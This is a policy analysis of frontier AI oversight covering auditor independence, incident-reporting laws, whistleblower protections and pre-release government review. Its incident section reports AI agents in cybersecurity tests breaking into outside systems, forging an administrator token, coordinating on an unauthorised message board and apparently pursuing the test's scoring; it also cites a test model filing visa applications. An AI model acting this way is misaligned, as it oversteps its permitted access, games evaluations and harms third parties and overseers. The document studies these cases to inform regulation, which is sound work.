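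A self-regulatory body is an organisation that an industry runs and pays for to police its own members. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan for the task force, Clayton may permit industry leaders to set one up for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which examines firms, fines them and can expel them from the business. It has real power because the law requires most brokers to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions.

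An AI body created under the present accord would have neither of these supports. A member that disliked a finding could leave, and a developer that had never joined would not be bound. The members would also have financial interests in one another, since Nvidia sells chips to the other signatories and has invested in several of them. But competitors understand each other's shortcuts better than most officials do, and each would have a reason to check that the others were not saving money on safety. A self-regulatory body could probably write useful technical standards fairly soon, but giving it the final decision on whether a member has met them would be much riskier.

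A levy would be fairly simple to collect, because Illinois will already charge large developers for the cost of administering its law and could collect audit fees in the same way. If five companies each paid $2 million a year, the $10 million would cover five audits at $1 million each and leave $5 million for re-checks and training. These amounts are small for companies of this size, so the disagreement would be over who chooses the auditor.

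With so few auditors, a purely random draw could send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company whose main danger is cyberattack. A regulator could instead draw from a short list of auditors with the right skills, and let the company object to one of them for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor. It could also fix the appointment for three years, so the company could not end it after one bad report. This would give up some of the protection that random assignment gave in Gujarat, but the auditor would still not depend on the client for the next contract, which is the most important part.

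### The shortage of assessors

Several kinds of organisation could audit AI developers. Large accounting firms know how to sample records, test internal controls and defend a finding, but most of their staff have never examined a frontier model. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but they are small and depend on companies for access. Security companies can test a developer's systems by attacking them, but seldom judge its governance. The obvious solution is to combine these skills in joint teams, which the Illinois law allows.

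Accounting firms may have a conflict of interest that the usual rules overlook. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give its staff access to Anthropic's Claude. Neither firm necessarily has a "financial interest" in the developer, meaning a share of its ownership, but a firm that earns commission on a company's product has a reason to speak well of that company. Regulators should therefore ask about commercial partnerships as well as shares.

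Individuals have conflicts of interest too. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, own their shares or hope to be hired by them. A rule against all such ties would exclude much of this talent. A weaker rule could require auditors to sell their shares and wait a year or two before auditing a former employer. That would exclude fewer people, but auditors might still be reluctant to offend a possible future employer.

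Even a well-staffed auditor would lack settled methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, names eight conditions that outside assessment must meet to be effective. It expects outsiders to reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than a purely internal review. But it warns that assessors cannot easily predict how people will use a system in different settings, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most or how they would arise. A licence cannot settle these disagreements, but it can require an assessor to explain which risks it looked for and why.

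A shortage of qualified auditors makes their independence harder to protect. If only two organisations are qualified, revoking one's licence would leave every developer dependent on the other, so a regulator may overlook faults that would normally justify revocation. American regulators have faced a similar problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms to audit most of the biggest public companies.

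The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. These reports would give some warning of a shortage, but a shortage could also delay the requirement to hire an IVO. Under the House text, very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO with capacity to take on the work. The bill sets no deadline for that licence, so if no applicant qualified, the requirement would never take effect. If only one qualified, every very large developer would have to hire the same organisation.

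## Incident reports and whistleblowers

With yearly audits, a regulator learns of problems long after people inside the company do. In the earlier example, 300 employees used a new model for nine days before the company finished its biological tests. The manager who overrode the access block knew the same day, but an auditor might not report it until the following year. Auditors also depend on the company's records, and some incidents first show up on the computers of people or organizations the model has attacked.

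Regulators can fill these gaps with reports that companies must file when something goes wrong, and with information from employees and outsiders. The Institute for Law & AI argues that companies might be reluctant to disclose serious events without a requirement, and that observing real incidents can help resolve disagreements about the technology.

### What companies must report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

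- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour.

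Requiring reports only after a death or injury leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, these laws would not require the developer to tell any of the three states until somebody was hurt. The European Union's Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classes the same theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the company must report within five days.

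| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Critical safety incidents, as listed above | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who reports | Every frontier developer | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
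| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
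| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, most of which count only if somebody has already been hurt. Read literally, it would not cover a developer that learned on Monday that thieves planned to use its stolen model against a hospital on Tuesday.

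An American report can be very short, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. In Europe the first report must also describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

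The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies must include any related pattern of near misses in a report on a serious incident, but they do not have to report a near miss by itself.

### When the clock starts

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a monitoring tool at a large developer flags an unusual transfer of data. On 2 March an engineer suspects that the data was model weights, and on 5 March the security team confirms it. Criminals later use the stolen model to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer learns of the death and its model's part in it at 2 p.m. on 24 March, while the hospital's systems are still down.

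| Regime | After the theft | After the developer learns of the death |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | By 8 April |
| New York and Illinois | No report | By 2 p.m. on 27 March |
| The states' 24-hour rule | Does not apply | By 2 p.m. on 25 March, if other patients are in danger |
| EU Code | By 7 March if the engineer's suspicion was reasonable, or by 10 March if the clock started with the confirmation | By 3 April for the death, or 26 March if the disruption of the hospital was serious and irreversible |

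The AI Office would learn of the theft at least two weeks before any of the states had a right to be told, which would leave enough time to warn hospitals.

The California and New York laws leave room for argument about when the reporting period starts. California's law does not define "discovering", so a company could say that an automated alert is not a discovery until a person has read it or a lawyer has decided what it means. The New York State Senate's text starts the 72 hours at a determination "or" a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, without specifying that the earlier one counts. The Illinois General Assembly's text closes this loophole by counting only the reasonable belief, so a company cannot gain time by putting off its determination.

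### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into real systems outside those tests. Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force at the time.

| Date | Who made it public | What became known |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions on its systems |
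| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also got into four accounts on other services, and a few more during other tests |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic | Its models had broken into outside systems in four incidents |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and separately METR with Redwood Research | Detailed accounts of the July attack |

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, told the public about it five days before OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described working with Hugging Face and notifying the maker of the software its models had exploited. Its later updates also mentioned the owners of the other affected services and several outside advisers. None of these statements mentions a report to a regulator, though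 OpenAI could have filed one confidentially.

In the state's view, California's law did not require a report. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. According to The Next Web, the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

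The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is far from clear whether the state definitions cover the attack. The strongest argument for coverage is under the clause on deception. CyberScoop describes an agent using a forged administrator token to gain control of a service inside OpenAI, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around its controls. The test was designed to measure hacking, so OpenAI could not easily claim that it was meant to provoke deception. A prosecutor would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow gave his view 16 days before the two detailed accounts appeared, and a regulator with the power to demand information might have waited for the facts.

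The EU reporting duty comes closer to covering this attack, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the internal prototype. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, the attack was probably a reportable cybersecurity breach. But CyberScoop reports that the prototype carried out most of the attack, and the AI Act's definition excludes models used only for research before release. The AI Office also could not enforce the duty until 2 August.

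Even under a clear duty to report, the deadline would have depended on which event started the reporting period. A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, and the company let the run continue. On 4 July, the service that the agents had taken over failed, and OpenAI took it offline. The attack on Hugging Face happened on the weekend of 11 July.

| If the clock had started on | 72 hours | EU, 5 days | California, 15 days |
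|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, the alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 4 July, the failure | 7 July | 9 July | 19 July |
| 11 July, the attack | 14 July | 16 July | 26 July |

OpenAI's statement of 21 July would have met only the most lenient of these nine deadlines. If the alert of 27 June had started a 72-hour reporting deadline, a regulator would have known about the escaping agents eleven days before they reached Hugging Face. But the alert alone might not have justified a "reasonable belief", and a regulator who received it might have done nothing.

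Outsiders also changed the account of the incident. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasts the victim's detailed report with OpenAI's brief update in late July. OpenAI had first described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board, and some 700 joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) adds that the agents pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. The motive matters to a regulator because a company that only guards its answer keys would not have fixed the problem. Forlini's *OpenAI,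 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

In a partly similar case, Anthropic's September assessment found no attempt at concealment by its models in the four incidents, but those did not include one reported by testers working for the UK government.

### Reports on internal use

The worst of these incidents came from models that their developers were running internally. Large developers must send the states quarterly summaries of the risks from such internal use. California receives these summaries and the incident reports through a confidential channel, which Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

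All three states exempt the summaries from freedom-of-information requests, and only staff who need the information may read them. California's emergency office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it does not cover internal use. Agencies in New York and Illinois can add whatever they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so their reports might include a cautious overview.

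New York lets its office pass the summaries to other government bodies. The California text in AGORA expressly allows this for incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether the state's emergency office could forward a worrying summary to the federal government.

Quarterly summaries are also too slow to serve as a warning. Two weeks passed between the alert at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model that had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks under the company's own rules. People outside OpenAI learned this because the company chose to announce it. Another company could have waited until its next summary, up to three months later. Neither California nor Illinois gives its agency an express right to see the full assessment behind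 a summary. A better rule would require companies to give notice within days whenever a model they use internally crosses one of their own thresholds.

### The White House demand

In October 2026 the leaders of the White House task force on AI warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. This would probably not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states, since it is hard to see how the applications could have injured anyone.

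Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safety rules). The system appears broader than the state laws, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The warning also did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

A House bill would fill some of these gaps. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would decide which models to cover and would tell congressional leaders about the most serious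 incidents within 48 hours. The requirement to report dangerous capabilities is the most useful part, because it applies even if no one has been harmed. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The states have prepared for a federal system. Each can let companies follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own incident rules, if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports.

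### How whistleblower protection works

Suppose a tester in California learns that her employer, a large developer, released a model before finishing the tests it had promised. She would have to consider the following steps.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a contractor may not, nor may a data-centre technician who notices somebody copying model weights. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

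To make a disclosure, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company is creating a catastrophic risk that seriously and specifically endangers the public, or that it has broken the law. The second is easier to show because a large developer must follow its own framework, so skipping a promised test is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Under California's act, a whistleblower may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, her superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or the state's emergency office, even though that office receives incident reports. Illinois added its own agency to the list. Anyone in California can report a critical safety incident to the emergency office, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

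Large developers must run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports, and must update the person who made the report every month. Directors and officers see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them. If only three people knew about the problem, though, the person who reported it will not stay anonymous for long.

If a company punishes an employee who made a report, she must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten other employees. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

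The act also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making these disclosures. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

Illinois imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but did not copy California's rules on the burden of proof. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections, so employees there have to rely on general state law.

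In the European Union, people who work with a provider can report possible violations through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The AI Office treats all of this information as confidential. The Code lists a ban on retaliation as one sign of a healthy company culture. The ban covers anyone who did work for the company, a wider group than California's "covered employee".

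U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect both employees and contractors throughout the AI industry. It has the same January deadline as Moran's bill.

### Underreporting and the example of aviation

California will publish the first official figures on how people use these channels. From 1 January 2027, its emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and its attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A low number could mean that little went wrong, that the definition excluded the problems that occurred, or that people did not report them.

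Evidence from other industries suggests that many incidents go unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' internal systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Administrators said staff had mostly not considered the other events reportable. AI regulators have reason to worry about this, because their definition of an incident is much harder to apply than "a patient was harmed".

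American aviation built its system around this problem. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain, but no system existed to pass on the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year.

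Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes many of the reports and issues alerts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

The AI laws differ from this in almost every respect. Companies file the incident reports, the body that receives them is often close to the one that sues, and near misses don't count. Whistleblower laws protect an employee who accuses the company, but they do little for an engineer who wants to report her own mistake. Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on a misconfiguration that connected test systems to the internet, and the engineer who first notices such an error may well be the one who made it.

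Aviation's approach to incident reporting would not be simple to copy. Pilots fear the FAA, which can promise them leniency, but AI engineers mostly fear their employers, and a regulator cannot promise leniency on an employer's behalf. Anonymity is also harder to protect in an industry with five to ten leading developers, where a paragraph of technical detail may identify the company and even the team. A neutral body could still collect reports of near misses and publish only patterns, such as "three developers found agents using the same flaw in a widely used software tool". Competitors could then check their own systems without learning which developers had reported the flaw.

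### Objections to wider reporting

Developers might reasonably fear having to file too many trivial reports. If a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and an agent exceeds its permissions in one of every 1,000, that makes 3,650 cases a year, more than a state emergency office could usefully read. The company could instead send a monthly count with a full description of the five worst cases, which would still show the regulator whether the rate was rising. The European Code already lets companies combine similar incidents in one report. At present, too few reports is the more pressing problem, since even the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold.

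Legal exposure is a more serious objection. Illinois sends incident reports directly to the attorney general, who enforces the act. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, even though OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily. The suit may make other developers less willing to report. In Europe, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, questions whether that principle will hold in practice. Legislators could adopt part of aviation's approach by barring the state from using a prompt near-miss report as evidence in a penalty case. The company would remain liable for any harm and for anything investigators discovered independently. The state would give up a few fines in return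 for earlier warnings, which seems a good trade while regulators know so little.

Companies also worry about leaks, because a report on a successful attack could show others how to repeat it. The states' confidentiality rules partly address this concern, and the short American format lets a first report omit technical details. But somebody could still break into the regulator's systems, which will hold the weaknesses of every major developer in one place. A state that asks for more detail will have to protect it about as well as the developers protect their own secrets, which emergency agencies have not had to do before.

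## Government approval before a model is released

A pre-release review is meant to find a danger while the developer can still hold the model back, whereas regulators learn from incident reports only after something has gone wrong. None of the three state laws provides for such a review. The federal government began reviewing releases in the summer of 2026 under a framework it has not published, and three bills in Congress would give it explicit power to block dangerous models.

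### From voluntary tests to licences

Voluntary testing is the lightest form of review. CAISI (the US Commerce Department's testing body) and the UK AI Security Institute examine models by agreement with the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI early access to models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that opposes licensing. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute can stop a release, and a developer can end the arrangement at any time.

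Under a notification rule, the developer must tell the government about a model but doesn't need an answer before releasing it. A waiting period adds a fixed delay. Under American merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A stop power lets an official ban or restrict a particular model. A licensing requirement makes every release unlawful until an authority approves it.

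The practical difference lies in what happens when the regulator does nothing.

| Form | If the regulator does nothing | Who has to make the case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The model goes out | Nobody | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute |
| Notification | The model goes out | Nobody | EU notice for models above 10^25 operations |
| Waiting period | The model goes out when the period ends | The government | US merger review |
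| Stop power | The model goes out | The government | Anthropic's draft bill |
| Licence | The model stays in the laboratory | The developer | New medicines |

An understaffed regulator with a stop power will therefore let some dangerous models through, while an understaffed licensing authority will hold back safe ones.

A stop power can also be so narrow that officials can hardly use it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic circulated in October. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Officials might struggle to prove that a risk is imminent. A model that can guide a novice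 through making a pathogen is a serious danger from the first day, even if there is no evidence that anyone is about to try. Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had advocated since June.

A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed something much stricter. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have barred an advanced system from interstate or foreign commerce until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported. The department would have had 90 days from enactment to set up the programme, according to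 LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025.

### China's filing system

China has required something close to prior approval for public chatbots since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must first complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator's local office examines the application and the national office makes the final decision. Although this is formally a filing, a service cannot lawfully launch until it is complete.

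A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Its staff check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

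By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year. The total had passed 500 by autumn 2025. A government can evidently approve several services a week if it standardises the tests and has the companies do most of the work.

The same tests would be of little use against catastrophic risk. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude remarks but not for instructions on making nerve gas. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can use a model for its own research without filing it. The first item on the list of risks is political content, which shows that a government can also require companies to restrict political speech once they need its permission.

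### Export controls and a limited preview

American policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). A leaked draft had allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The final order called the framework voluntary and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

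Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, though, everyone lost access, perhaps because a public service can't easily check every user's nationality.

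The order followed a report from another company, not a government test. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) recounts that the company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* identifies the company as Amazon. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The administration did not explain why it had lifted the controls or what Anthropic had changed.

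Meanwhile, OpenAI had finished GPT-5.6 and shown the government its plans. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about twelve days.

The administration finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

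### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models.

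The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives his fullest account of the reasoning. He argues that several steps together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may use it, though no single step created a licence. The export controls on Anthropic also showed other developers what could happen to them. Within two weeks, OpenAI had received a request of its own and accepted it.

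A legal analysis published in Just Security that June gave more weight to the word "voluntary", arguing that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to do so. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) made nearly the opposite criticism to Conner's in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

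Conner seems right about the effect on the leading American laboratories. The administration found it could use export control law, though that law was written for other purposes, and a developer that has seen a competitor's product disappear overnight will hesitate to refuse a request. "Licensing" describes the law less accurately, since no published rule forbids a release without the government's consent. The word may also make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the standard, knows roughly when to expect a decision and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no published deadline for the government's answer.

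Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to secrecy and to the president's sole control. He points out that an administration could currently treat one political party's national committee as a "trusted partner" in secret before an election and deny the other party the same model. He wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found people in the industry longing for a return to Biden-style regulation, which suggests that some of them want clearer rules too.

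### The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her, has not formally joined the new one.

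| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations (IVOs) | IVOs |
| Who can block | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government; in the July text, the Commerce Secretary |
| Standard | Safety standards set by the government | The conditions for approval | No binding federal safety standards |
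| How soon | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Approval before each release | July text: an IVO reports an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then act |
| Internal use | Tests before internal deployment | Approval tied to release | July text: IVOs assess internal use, and an emergency order can cover a model still in development |

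Only MONITOR would create a true licence. Hashim and colleagues do not describe what a developer would have to show to get one, and much would depend on that. If the developer had to prove that its model was safe, it could not honestly do so with today's tests. If it only had to submit an IVO's report, approval might become automatic. In September, Schiff had favoured placing independent monitors inside the companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

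SAFE comes closest to bank supervision, because officials would be at the company before there was a finished model to approve. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the power to stop models as a targeted one for serious and immediate danger. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

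Its most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the resources that go into building them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Inspectors could check a limit on computing power against chip records, but a limit on abilities would need a more reliable measure than evaluators now have.

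FRONTIER would interfere least with releases. Sexton mainly criticizes the July text for not requiring anyone, whether an IVO or an official, to approve a model before release. If an IVO discovered an imminent danger in time, the Secretary could suspend the model. But if a company released a new model in March and the IVO's six-monthly report was due in June, the public might use the model for three months before any outsider judged its safeguards.

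The sponsors will probably have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### The case for mandatory review

Sexton's first argument for compulsory review is that a company can abandon voluntary testing at any time. Companies are most likely to do so when they have something to hide or are trying to catch up with a competitor. A compulsory rule would also protect careful developers, because a company that spent a month on testing would no longer fall a month behind a less careful competitor.

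Sexton compares frontier models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, since American manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and the safety regulator does not approve cars before sale. Medicines are a better example, because a drug company must run trials and persuade the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But those trials measure how often the medicine harms patients similar to those who will take it, and nobody can run a comparable trial of how often an AI model causes a catastrophe.

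Aircraft may be the closest comparison, because engineers certify them partly by reasoning about failures that have never happened. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new airliners and major changes to their design. But the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on the developer's own tests could likewise approve an unsafe model.

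Review before release is most valuable for open models, because their release cannot be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people will have copied them before any official can react. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers it controlled or could cut off. The White House framework nevertheless leaves out open models. A law covering them would face constitutional difficulties, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only limited room to regulate them.

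### What a delay costs

In November 2026 METR estimated that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the growth over a delay of *t* months is:

growth factor = 2^(*t*/3.6)

The table applies this to several delays. It starts from a task length of 27 hours, the longest METR gave for public models. Ten months is the FDA's usual target for deciding on a new drug after accepting the application for review.

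| Delay | Doublings | Growth factor | 27-hour tasks become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days, the limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 29 hours |
| 30 days, the maximum in the executive order | 0.27 | 1.21 | 33 hours |
| 90 days, the leaked draft | 0.82 | 1.77 | 48 hours |
| 10 months, an FDA-style review | 2.8 | 6.9 | 185 hours |
| 18 months, the phase-in under SAFE | 5 | 32 | 864 hours |

A 30-day review therefore lasts about a quarter of a doubling period. The model will still be near the frontier at release, and the developer can keep training its successor during the review. After a ten-month review, the approved model would be badly out of date. As an example of slow approval, Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

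The last row shows how much models could advance before most of SAFE's protections begin. If SAFE became law in March 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in September 2028. By then, models might be completing tasks that take a skilled person more than five months of full-time work, under safety rules drafted when the limit was closer to three or four days. The trend may not hold that long, and METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so a factor of 32 in task length does not mean 32 times the danger. Even so, for anyone concerned about slow review, the 18-month delay is a much bigger problem than the 30-day review. Officials could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but they would have to decide when to do so without most of the testing the bill is supposed to provide.

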